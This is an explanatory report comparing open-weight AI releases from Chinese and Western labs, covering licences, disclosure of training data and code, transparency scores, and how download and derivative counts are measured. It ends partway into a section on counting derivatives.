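# Open-Weight AI from Chinese and Western Labs: Has the Balance of Openness Shifted?

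## Open weights, and what a shift in openness would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and people use it through an app or a paid programming interface. Until 2024 Western companies published most of the widely used open-weight models. Since the summer of 2025 Chinese companies have led on most measures of use, while the strongest American models have stayed closed. People use the phrase "balance of openness" to mean at least four different things, and whether the balance has shifted from the West to China depends on which one they mean.

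### What the weights are

A large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and the model produces gibberish. A training algorithm then runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials that together hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, a fairly short program that applies them, and a big enough computer can run the model without help from the company that trained it.

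Open-weight models vary widely in size, and so do the computers needed to run them. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 0.6 billion weights and can run on a phone. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Even at one byte per weight, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, far more than a desktop computer can hold in memory. Most people are therefore free to download K3 but need someone else to run it for them.

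### What downloading changes

Someone who uses a closed model sends text to a company and gets text back. The company can see the text, and it can raise the price, change the model without notice or turn the customer away. Someone who holds the weights avoids these risks. A hospital can run the model in its own building and keep patient records there. A programmer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples, such as a firm's contracts. Researchers can study the model's internal calculations as well as its answers, and can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Anyone can pass on a copy, altered or not, as far as the licence allows.

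In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of the Chinese labs, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the models' appeal to these freedoms. They say users adopted DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because the models were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, not because they were the best at everything.

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it, though. They go through a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. If the host is the developer, the privacy argument mostly doesn't apply, because a person typing into DeepSeek's own app sends data to DeepSeek, much as a ChatGPT user sends it to OpenAI. But the host can also be an unrelated company in another country, which is possible only because the weights are public.

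Releasing weights is also irreversible. If OpenAI finds a serious flaw in a closed model, it can patch the model or switch it off the same day. A lab that has published weights can take down its own download page, but it can't change or delete the copies other people already have. Some safeguards also aren't part of the release, such as filters that screen requests on the developer's servers. Refusals that the lab trained into the weights are included, but users can often remove them by fine-tuning.

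DeepSeek itself gave this reasoning in a risk policy published in December 2026. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), the company acknowledges that its control drops sharply once the weights are released, since users can modify the model and run it without the company's protections. DeepSeek therefore runs its tests without those protections on any model it plans to publish, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

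### Derivatives, distillation and mixture-of-experts

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights by training them further, merging them with another set or compressing them. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the main public repository of open-weight models, which hosts most public derivatives.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek distilled R1, a model that works through problems step by step, into smaller Qwen and Llama models of between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, training them to imitate its reasoning with less computation. The Llama versions are hard to assign to a country because their original weights came from Meta in California and their reasoning style came from DeepSeek in Hangzhou. They count as American in a tally of derivatives by country of the base model.

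A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each piece of text. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time, so it needs enough memory to hold them all but does only about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that using them all would require. The idea came from outside China, and the French company Mistral used it before R1 was built. It suits labs that are short of chips, and American export controls have kept the most advanced chips from Chinese labs since 2022.

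### The labs, and how they got here

These are the developers that matter most for the comparison.

| Lab | Base | Open-weight family | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Large technology company and China's leading cloud provider |
| DeepSeek | China | V and R series | Startup that grew out of a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Startup with money from Alibaba and Tencent |
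| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | GLM | Company spun out of Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | China | M series | Startup |
| Meta | US | Llama | Owner of Facebook |
| Google | US | Gemma | Keeps its stronger Gemini models closed |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss | Keeps its stronger GPT models closed |
| NVIDIA | US | Nemotron | The leading maker of AI chips |
| Ai2 | US | Olmo | Non-profit research institute |
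| Mistral | France | Mistral, Mixtral | Startup |

Google and OpenAI release the weights of a weaker model family and sell access to a stronger one, while the Chinese labs in the table have more often released the weights of their flagships. In *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, Lim and Wen (2026) describe top American models as mostly closed and comparable Chinese ones as mostly open, though they add that this need not be a deliberate geopolitical strategy.

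The balance was the opposite not long ago, and a few dates show how quickly it shifted. The dates for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and the download lead come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models.

- **2023:** Meta releases the first Llama. Many Chinese labs build their early models on it.
- **July 2024:** Meta releases Llama 3.1. In the second half of the year Llama reaches its peak as a base for derivatives.
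- **September 2024:** Alibaba releases Qwen2.5, and developers begin to move from Llama and Mistral to Qwen.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1. A week later NVIDIA suffers the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in US history.
- **Late July 2025:** Chinese models overtake American ones in cumulative downloads.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI publishes two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2 nearly six years before.
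- **July 2026:** Moonshot unveils Kimi K3 in the middle of the month and puts out the full suite on the 27th.
- **3 December 2026:** DeepSeek publishes a policy on when it will withhold weights.

DeepSeek's policy assigns each new model to one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model can be released after routine checks. One that equals or beats it needs further analysis and approval. If a model reaches the level of the world's best models in any of these areas, DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless it has documented a sufficient margin of safety. The policy also reaffirms the company's commitment to open weights. On 4 December, Guancha noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website.

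Under rules like these, open release is easiest for a lab that is behind. A Chinese lab that caught up with the American frontier would face the strictest tier on the models people most want. Beijing may have come to a similar view. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that by early July China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as a ban on public release.

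### Four questions in one phrase

The "balance of openness" between China and the West involves four questions, and they have different answers.

Weights are only one part of what a lab can disclose about a model. It can also release the training data, the training code, and an account of the many decisions made along the way. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the term "open-source AI" for models that come with training code and sufficient information about the data. Most open-weight models don't meet that definition, wherever they come from.

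Counts of models, downloads, derivatives and token share (the share of a hosting service's text that a given model handles) measure how much labs release and how much people use those releases. Most headlines about a Chinese lead rest on these counts.

*How useful are the models?* A model can be popular because it is small and free. Its capabilities, reliability, cost and distance behind the best closed model each have to be tested separately.

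A developer in Nairobi may run a Chinese model on American chips, with software first developed at an American company, in a data centre owned by another firm. Each supplier has some hold over the developer, and the model's maker may have the least.

Kimi K3 shows how much the answers can differ. In the month of its release, Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Chinese state-media report, put Chinese models at 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, more than any other country's. China led in use but trailed in capability, since Moonshot's own benchmarks placed K3 generally ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5, a closed American model. Moonshot also needed other companies' computers to serve K3. Three days after the unveiling, it ran out of computing capacity and had to stop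 taking new subscribers. Krywko cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expected outside platforms such as the American company Databricks to host K3 once the weights were out.

### Two views of the shift

On one view, Chinese releases have moved the centre of open AI to China. The best evidence is which models developers build on, since making a derivative of a model takes more commitment than downloading it. Lambert and Brand find that the share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosts, Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed rose from under 3 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months.

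USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US congressional commission that monitors China, describes a feedback loop in which open weights and low prices bring in users, whose work with the models leads to improvements, which bring in more users. It counts over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. This view doesn't depend on Chinese models being the best. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* acknowledges that they generally lag behind the top American ones and treats the race as being also about who uses the models and how. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

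Skeptics accept most of these numbers but think they overstate the change. Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems, but reply that every other usage measure they could find shows the same trend. That is a fair reply about the direction of the trend, but a weaker one about the size of the gap.

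James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist whom Krywko interviewed, warns that with an open-weight model "we might not know what's in there", because the developer can keep the data and the training history secret. This secrecy is a good reason not to call the Chinese releases open source. It is a weaker argument that the balance has not shifted, since Llama's training data are secret too.

The third objection concerns the hardware and software that models rely on. Chinese labs still want American chips, and much of the world's AI software was developed in the West, including PyTorch, the toolkit from Meta that researchers use to build most models. Meinhardt and colleagues think China has pulled ahead in adoption, but they warn that downloads and derivatives don't determine who benefits. They think more depends on who controls the hardware and software that turn a model into a working service.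 They also noted in December 2025 that the Chinese lead was only a year old and might not last.

So the two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether wide use gives a model's maker any power over its users. The weights alone give very little. A programmer who has downloaded Qwen can keep it for good whatever Alibaba does, and relies on Alibaba only for the next version, which a rival's model might replace. In South Africa and other African countries, Huawei has been marketing a cloud package that includes DeepSeek. A government office that buys it gets its model, servers and technical support from Chinese companies, and would have to replace all of them to leave. Both customers are using Chinese open-weight AI, and no one can tell them apart from a download count.

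## How much Chinese and Western labs disclose

In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Qwen's page on Hugging Face describes it as the first open model in the company's top "Max" class, and anyone can download the weights and configuration files there. But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists both the training data and the training methods as undisclosed.

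The model Alibaba offers for download also differs somewhat from the one it sells, Qwen3.8-Max. The paid version accepts images, comes with built-in tools and can answer without reasoning at length first. The open version handles only text and always reasons before it answers. Users therefore learn little from the label "open" unless they know which parts the lab released.

### What a release can contain

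The weights and the inference code (the program that applies them) are enough to run, fine-tune or compress a model. The rest of a release mainly helps people who want to understand the model or build another one.

Training code, the program that produced the weights, lets another lab see choices that a written description would leave out. If the lab also has data and chips, it can repeat the training with one change and see the effect.

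Access to training data lets outsiders check whether a model was trained on test questions, which can inflate its scores. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere gave a Qwen2.5 mathematics model the first 60 percent of each question in a popular maths test, and it completed more than half of them word for word. It couldn't do this for any question in a test released after the model. The older questions were almost certainly in its training data, but the researchers had to infer this from its output because they couldn't search the data.

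A technical report describes how the lab built the model, sometimes including the cost and the ideas that failed. Competitors can copy a method from a good report even when they can't rebuild the model. Safety documentation lists the dangers the lab tested for and the results. The licence determines what a downloader may lawfully do with everything else the lab releases, though it gives no information about the model itself.

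### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running it, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

The rule on data is looser, since the developer must describe the data but doesn't have to release them. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must explain where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered them, and where to get any that are public or for sale.

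Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy objected to this exception, arguing that nobody can properly study or rebuild a model without its data, just as nobody can properly study a program without its source code. The Initiative replied that developers can't lawfully share some data. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, and a lab may be allowed to train on copyrighted text but not to republish it. Requiring the data would have limited open-source AI to models trained only on freely shareable material. Meta, by contrast, rejected the definition as too strict and continued to call Llama open source.

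The critics seem right that studying a model can require the training data itself, since a description of the text wouldn't have helped the Fudan researchers much. But the dispute hardly affects a comparison of the big Chinese and Western labs, because DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Meta publish neither the data nor a description nearly as detailed as the definition requires. When the Initiative tested its definition on existing models, Ai2's OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

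### What the licences allow

MIT and Apache 2.0 are short, standard software licences. MIT lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds a patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues over patents in the work. It also requires people to mark the files they have changed. Neither licence limits how many customers a user can have or what they do with the model.

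DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, as did Mistral for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Alibaba used Apache 2.0 again on 4 December 2026 for a model with 35 billion weights, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when a model is released need Meta's permission to use it, which Meta can refuse. Anyone who builds on Llama and distributes the result must display "Built with Llama" and start the name of any new model with "Llama". All users must follow a policy that bans certain uses, including military ones. Meta does not license Llama 4 to people or companies based in the European Union, though they may use other companies' products that contain the model.

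By comparison, R1's licence looks very generous. But not all Chinese licences were loose, even before the terms for the largest models tightened in 2026. An older Qwen licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, required commercial users to request a licence from Alibaba once they passed 100 million monthly users, a much lower threshold than Meta's.

Moonshot is the clearest case of a lab tightening its licence terms. Willison (2026) recounts in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the company released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, with the added condition that products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence keeps that condition and adds one for hosts. A host that, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

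The $20 million threshold counts all of the company's revenue, not just revenue from K3, so Amazon would exceed it before serving the model to anyone. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A bank that runs K3 for its own staff needs no agreement, and neither does a company that builds K3 into one feature of an app.

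Moonshot's threshold affects most of the hosts that could serve K3, while Meta's affects only a few giant companies. K3 is so large that most people need a host. Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Hosts would probably match that price if they had to negotiate with Moonshot first, but the high cost of running a model with 2.8 trillion weights could also explain it. Willison also credits Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

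Alibaba now gives away smaller models and sells access to its best one, much as Google does with Gemma and Gemini. It released the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 but put the Max model under a custom licence with added limits, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). Three months later it launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Alibaba says Qwen3.8 was the only Max-class model it had ever opened, though Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the Qwen4-Max launch with earlier Qwen flagships.

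MiniMax banned commercial use of M2.7 without written permission, according to *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* by Old Zhang's AI Learning. A small firm could build a product on Llama 4 under Meta's much-criticised licence, but it would need MiniMax's permission before selling anything that used M2.7.

### Five releases compared

The table compares five well-known open-weight releases from 2025, four American and one Chinese.

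| | Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | R1 (DeepSeek) | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Llama 4 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training data | Yes | In part | No | No | No |
| Technical report | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Brief on training | None |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | NVIDIA's own; allows commercial use | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Meta's own; use policy and user threshold |
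| Safety documentation | Test results | Model card | Little at first, more later | Extensive | Model card |

Olmo 3 is the most complete release. Ai2 published the code, the text used at each stage of training, and snapshots of the model taken during training. It also offers a tool that searches the training data for passages matching the model's answers. With Olmo 3, the Fudan researchers could have looked up the test questions in the training data. NVIDIA released a large part of Nemotron 3's data but held back the data it had no right to redistribute.

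Llama 4, also American, is the least complete of the five. In this group, a lab's business is a better guide to its openness than its nationality. Ai2 is a non-profit that exists to do open research. NVIDIA sells chips, so it loses little if others copy its models. DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta compete on the models themselves, and they kept their data and training code private.

Europe also has a complete release, Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre published in September 2025 with its weights, its training code and the means to rebuild its data. Chinese examples are less prominent. One is MAP-Neo, a small model from 2024 with published data and code, which came from a research community working with the Chinese startup 01.AI. None of these fully open models is close in size to Kimi K3. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights.

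### Fewer downloads come with known data

Most people don't use the fully open models, and the proportion who do has been falling. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, combined Hugging Face's download records with hand-labelled information about the most popular models. Models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025.

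About two-thirds of the fall came before 2025, while American and European models still dominated. The version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* submitted to a journal puts the share at 58.5 percent in 2023 and 53.5 percent in 2024. Chinese labs took the lead in downloads only in 2025, so their rise doesn't explain the fall very well.

Much of the decline also reflects a change in what people download. In 2022, three-quarters of downloads were of models that classify text or turn it into numbers for searching. Many were small, and the best known, Google's BERT, was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. By 2025 these models made up less than a quarter of downloads, and people were downloading more chatbots and image generators, whose makers have stronger commercial and legal reasons not to disclose their training data. The same labs didn't necessarily become twice as secretive,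 but someone choosing a popular open model today is much less likely to be able to find out what it was trained on.

DeepSeek and Qwen probably caused part of the last drop, from 53.5 to about 39 percent, since they made up 14 percent of recent downloads and neither publishes its training data. But Meta and Mistral had already made it normal to withhold training data for open-weight language models.

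Longpre and colleagues first described 2025 as the year when downloads of open-weight models overtook those of "truly open source" ones. In the journal version, they claim only that downloads of models without enough data disclosure overtook those of models that meet the Open Source Initiative's data requirement. The narrower claim is better because a model that meets the data requirement can still fail on its licence or code.

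### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 companies and its flagship model as of May 2025. For example, they asked whether the company said how much data it used and whether it reported tests for risks when it released the model. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, 30 the model itself and 36 what happens after release. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies then had a chance to respond.

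IBM came first with 95 points. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The scores by topic are more informative than the totals, and are shown here for five of the models as percentages of available points. OpenAI's o3 is closed and the other four are open-weight.

| Topic | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 | Llama 4 | OpenAI o3 | IBM Granite 3.3 |
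|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | 17 | 17 | 33 | 8 | 100 |
| What the data contain | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Computing used in training | 44 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| Basic facts about the model | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 100 |
| Risks | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Safety measures in the model | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Monitoring after release | 0 | 0 | 29 | 71 | 100 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed much more than OpenAI about how they built their models, but much less about the models' dangers. Meta's pattern of disclosure was closer to theirs than to OpenAI's. DeepSeek ranked third of the 13 companies for disclosure about computing, behind IBM and Writer, an American business-software firm. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that a company that releases weights will be open about anything else, and gives DeepSeek, Meta and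 Alibaba as examples.

The gaps between Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are too small to mean much. Meta filled in a report for the researchers. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't, so the researchers assembled their answers from public documents. Companies' responses to their draft scores raised the final scores by almost ten points on average. If DeepSeek had taken part as Meta did, it might have beaten Meta by more than one point.

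The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since 55 of the 100 questions were new and several of the old ones were stricter, but some of it comes from companies disclosing less. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and published no technical report for Llama 4, after publishing a long and detailed one for Llama 3.

The Index also leaves out some of the most relevant developers. It covers only companies, which excludes Ai2. NVIDIA declined to take part, and Zhipu, now Z.ai, didn't reply. American companies score higher on average than the others in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), mainly because they reveal more about what happens after release. The sample includes only two Chinese companies, so this is weak evidence about Chinese labs in general.

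The scores are also more than a year old. Stan reports that when Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026, the company said it had removed training data meant to improve cyberattack skills and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Alibaba would presumably now score above zero for safety measures, although that score would be based on a model that cannot be downloaded.

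### Are Chinese labs more open?

For most of 2025, Chinese labs were more open than Western ones in the sense of releasing a flagship model's weights under a permissive licence. DeepSeek did this with R1, and no large American lab did the same. The case was weaker by December 2026, because Moonshot had placed restrictions on companies that host its models and Alibaba had closed its flagship. The leading Chinese labs were never ahead in releasing training data and training code, and the most complete releases come from Ai2, NVIDIA, IBM and the Swiss group.

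Defenders of the Chinese labs can reply that this undervalues their technical reports. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a training method called GRPO. The model attempts the same problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that beat the group's average. GRPO saved a lot of memory and computing because it didn't need the second large model that the usual method at the time used to estimate how well an answer was going. DeepSeek then used GRPO to train R1 and explained how, while OpenAI was keeping the workings of its own reasoning models secret. Ai2 and NVIDIA used versions of GRPO for Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, so the most open American models depend partly on a method that a Chinese lab published.

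DeepSeek's report on R1 described two approaches that hadn't worked, which can save other labs months of work. A revised version, published in *Nature* in September 2025 after peer review, included a section on safety and stated that the computing used to turn DeepSeek's existing base model into R1 cost $294,000.

For a rival lab with its own data and chips, DeepSeek's explanation of its methods may well be more useful than Olmo 3's data, though a list of released files doesn't show this. But readers have to take much of a report on trust. Within days of R1's release, engineers at Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to recreate the data and training code that DeepSeek had left out. They could follow the method, but they had to assemble their own problems and couldn't check what R1 had been trained on.

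The argument also fits DeepSeek better than it fits Chinese labs in general. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max before publishing a technical report on it, as Meta had done with Llama 4.

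## Counting releases, downloads and derivatives

Most claims that Chinese open-weight models have overtaken Western ones rely on data from Hugging Face. The data are public and detailed, but the results vary widely, mostly because people use different counting rules. One study puts China's share of downloads at 6 percent under one rule and 17 percent under another. Other reports arrive at 41, 44 or 56 percent.

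### What Hugging Face records

A download is a request, sent by a person clicking a button or by a program, to the server that stores a model's files. A company whose software fetches the same model every morning therefore adds about 30 downloads a month.

Software tests cause many of these repeated pulls. Programmers who maintain AI software run automatic tests whenever they change the code, and some of the tests load a real model, mostly a tiny one because it loads quickly. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues mention vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose tests keep fetching OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Lambert and Brand add that tests can use a small model with an unusual design to represent every later model with the same design.

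Download totals can be absurdly high. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's August 2026 report, lists 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers for searching. That is more than the combined total, over more than two years, for all the language models from China that Lambert and Brand track. The model had 5,156 likes. Of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026.

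Download counts also miss most use through hosting services, since a service may download a model only once. They therefore understate the use of very large models more than that of small ones.

The counts also leave out downloads from other sites, most importantly ModelScope, Alibaba's own model site, which many developers in China use instead of Hugging Face. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) notes that people tend to use models from their own region the most, so this omission probably understates the use of Chinese models especially. Test traffic has the opposite effect, because Alibaba makes many of the small models that programs download repeatedly. It is hard to tell which error is larger.

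### Two rules, two leaders

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs to remove some of this noise. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million on the site, from June 2020 to August 2025.

Because software keeps fetching old models, they also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They reasoned that a better or cheaper version usually appears within a year, so later downloads come mostly from outdated programs. The rule discards some real use. If a researcher uses one model for three years to keep experiments comparable, downloads after the first year aren't counted.

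Under this rule, American organisations account for 27.5 percent of all downloads since 2020 and Chinese ones for 6.3 percent. Among models created in the last year of the study, Chinese organisations lead with 17.1 percent of downloads to 15.8 percent for American ones. Both results are correct, but the all-time figure includes the years before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together took between 40 and 60 percent of downloads. Any newcomer would need a long time to outweigh those earlier downloads.

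A lead of 1.3 points is small, though, compared with the share of downloads not assigned to any country. In the same year, models uploaded by individual users made up 33.8 percent of downloads, and those uploaded by online groups without a national base made up another 23.8 percent. The largest single uploader was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 percent, almost as much as all of China. It mainly republishes other people's models in compressed form so that they run on an ordinary computer. Downloads of its Qwen and Llama copies count as "international". Two of the ten most downloaded models that year were compressed copies of this sort, a Llama with 1.0 percent and a Qwen with 0.9 percent, and neither counted toward its maker's country.

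Longpre and colleagues also use a second method, which credits the maker of the original model. Their charts of how shares changed over time use this method and show Germany as a prominent recent contributor, although German organisations uploaded only 0.4 percent of the recent total. This is probably because hobbyists republish large numbers of adapted image generators that German developers originally made. Crediting the original makers could also widen China's narrow lead over the US or reverse it.

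### Where 41 and 44 percent come from

Newspapers most often quote a Chinese share of 41 percent, from Hugging Face's spring report of March 2026. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, that figure covers the year to February 2026, and the American share was 36.5 percent.

These two shares add up to 77.5 percent. In Longpre's data for the year to August 2025, China and the US together had only 32.9 percent, because 57.6 percent went to uploaders without a country. Suppose we leave those uploaders out and divide again:

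China: 17.1 / (100 − 57.6) = 40.3 percent

United States: 15.8 / (100 − 57.6) = 37.3 percent

That is very close to Hugging Face's result. The match may be partly coincidence, since the two periods are six months apart and Hugging Face could have calculated its figure differently, for example by crediting base models. But it shows that China's share can rise from 17 to about 40 percent without any additional downloads.

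The 44 percent figure comes instead from a public dashboard that Longpre and colleagues run alongside their paper. The Decoder published a table from it that gives China 44 percent and the US 28 percent of downloads in 2025, counting each model's downloads only in its first year. AI World used the same dashboard and rule and got just over 45 percent for China.

The dashboard can't use the internal logs, so it counts repeated downloads. The researchers' paper calls the results "slightly different", which seems too mild. France's 30.8 million downloads make up 0.5 percent of the table, so the total must be around 6 billion for 2025 alone, whereas the cleaned data contain 2.2 billion for more than five years. Chinese models probably gain so much from counting repeats because servers and test programs keep downloading small Qwen models. Some of that is real use, such as a company starting more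 copies of a model to serve more customers, but the raw count doesn't distinguish it from the rest.

### The ATOM Report's narrower sample

Lambert and Brand count more narrowly, tracking only language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and the small models that sort text or prepare it for searching, which dominate the site's totals but have little to do with the competition between labs. They assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

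By March 2026 the Chinese models in this sample had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, the American models 723 million and the European models 163 million. A year earlier the American models had led the Chinese ones by 177 million to 97 million. Over that year Chinese downloads grew almost twelvefold, while American downloads quadrupled.

| Count | What it includes | Period | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
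| Longpre and colleagues, all time | All types of model; one download per user per day | June 2020 to August 2025 | 6.3% | 27.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues, recent | Same, for models created in the last year | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face, spring report | Downloads on the site | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Public dashboard | Raw downloads in a model's first year | 2025 | 44% | 28% |
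| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models; cumulative | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The crossover date, late July 2025, is less certain than it looks. For the period up to 10 July 2025, Lambert and Brand used data from Hugging Face and removed suspicious spikes. After that they used their own daily counts and didn't remove spikes. China passed the US almost exactly where the two series join, and its lead at the end of July was only 23 million downloads. A different filter could easily move the date by some weeks.

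In February 2026, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, compared with 71.2 million for the next eight major developers combined. The change of method can't explain this gap, because all of these figures come from the unfiltered series.

### How small is a small model?

Nearly every report on open models says that small ones dominate, but the reports define "small" differently. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 about Hugging Face's summer report, says that among models whose size is known, those with under 1 billion weights get 83 percent of downloads and those with over 100 billion get 1 percent. Lambert and Brand find that about three-quarters of downloads go to models with under 10 billion weights. Models with 7 to 9 billion get a third of the total, more than any other size range.

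Both are right about their own samples. Hugging Face includes models like all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has far fewer than a billion weights and can't hold a conversation. Lambert and Brand leave those out, and language models that write usable text are usually bigger. Reading the 83 percent as a figure for chatbots would wrongly suggest that people mostly use ones too small to be useful. An 8-billion-weight model can summarise a contract, even though it is much smaller than Kimi K3.

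The comparison between countries also changes when the language models are grouped by size. These were the most downloaded models in each of Lambert and Brand's size classes on 23 May 2026.

| Weights | Most downloaded model | Downloads | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | China |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8 million | China |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 152.4 million | US |
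| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 million | US |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B | 21.6 million | US |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million | US |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | China |

American models come first in four of the seven size classes. China leads the total because Alibaba publishes many popular small models, and small models get the most downloads. Seven of the ten most downloaded models with between 1 and 5 billion weights are Qwens. Automated tests also inflate download counts the most at these sizes, so the table gives some support to the view that the Chinese lead is exaggerated. However, two of the leading American models are Llama models from 2024, and the table counts lifetime downloads, which favors older models.

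### Counting derivatives

Derivatives are a better sign of commitment than downloads, but they are not much easier to count. Published counts of Qwen derivatives range from 113,000 to over 300,000.

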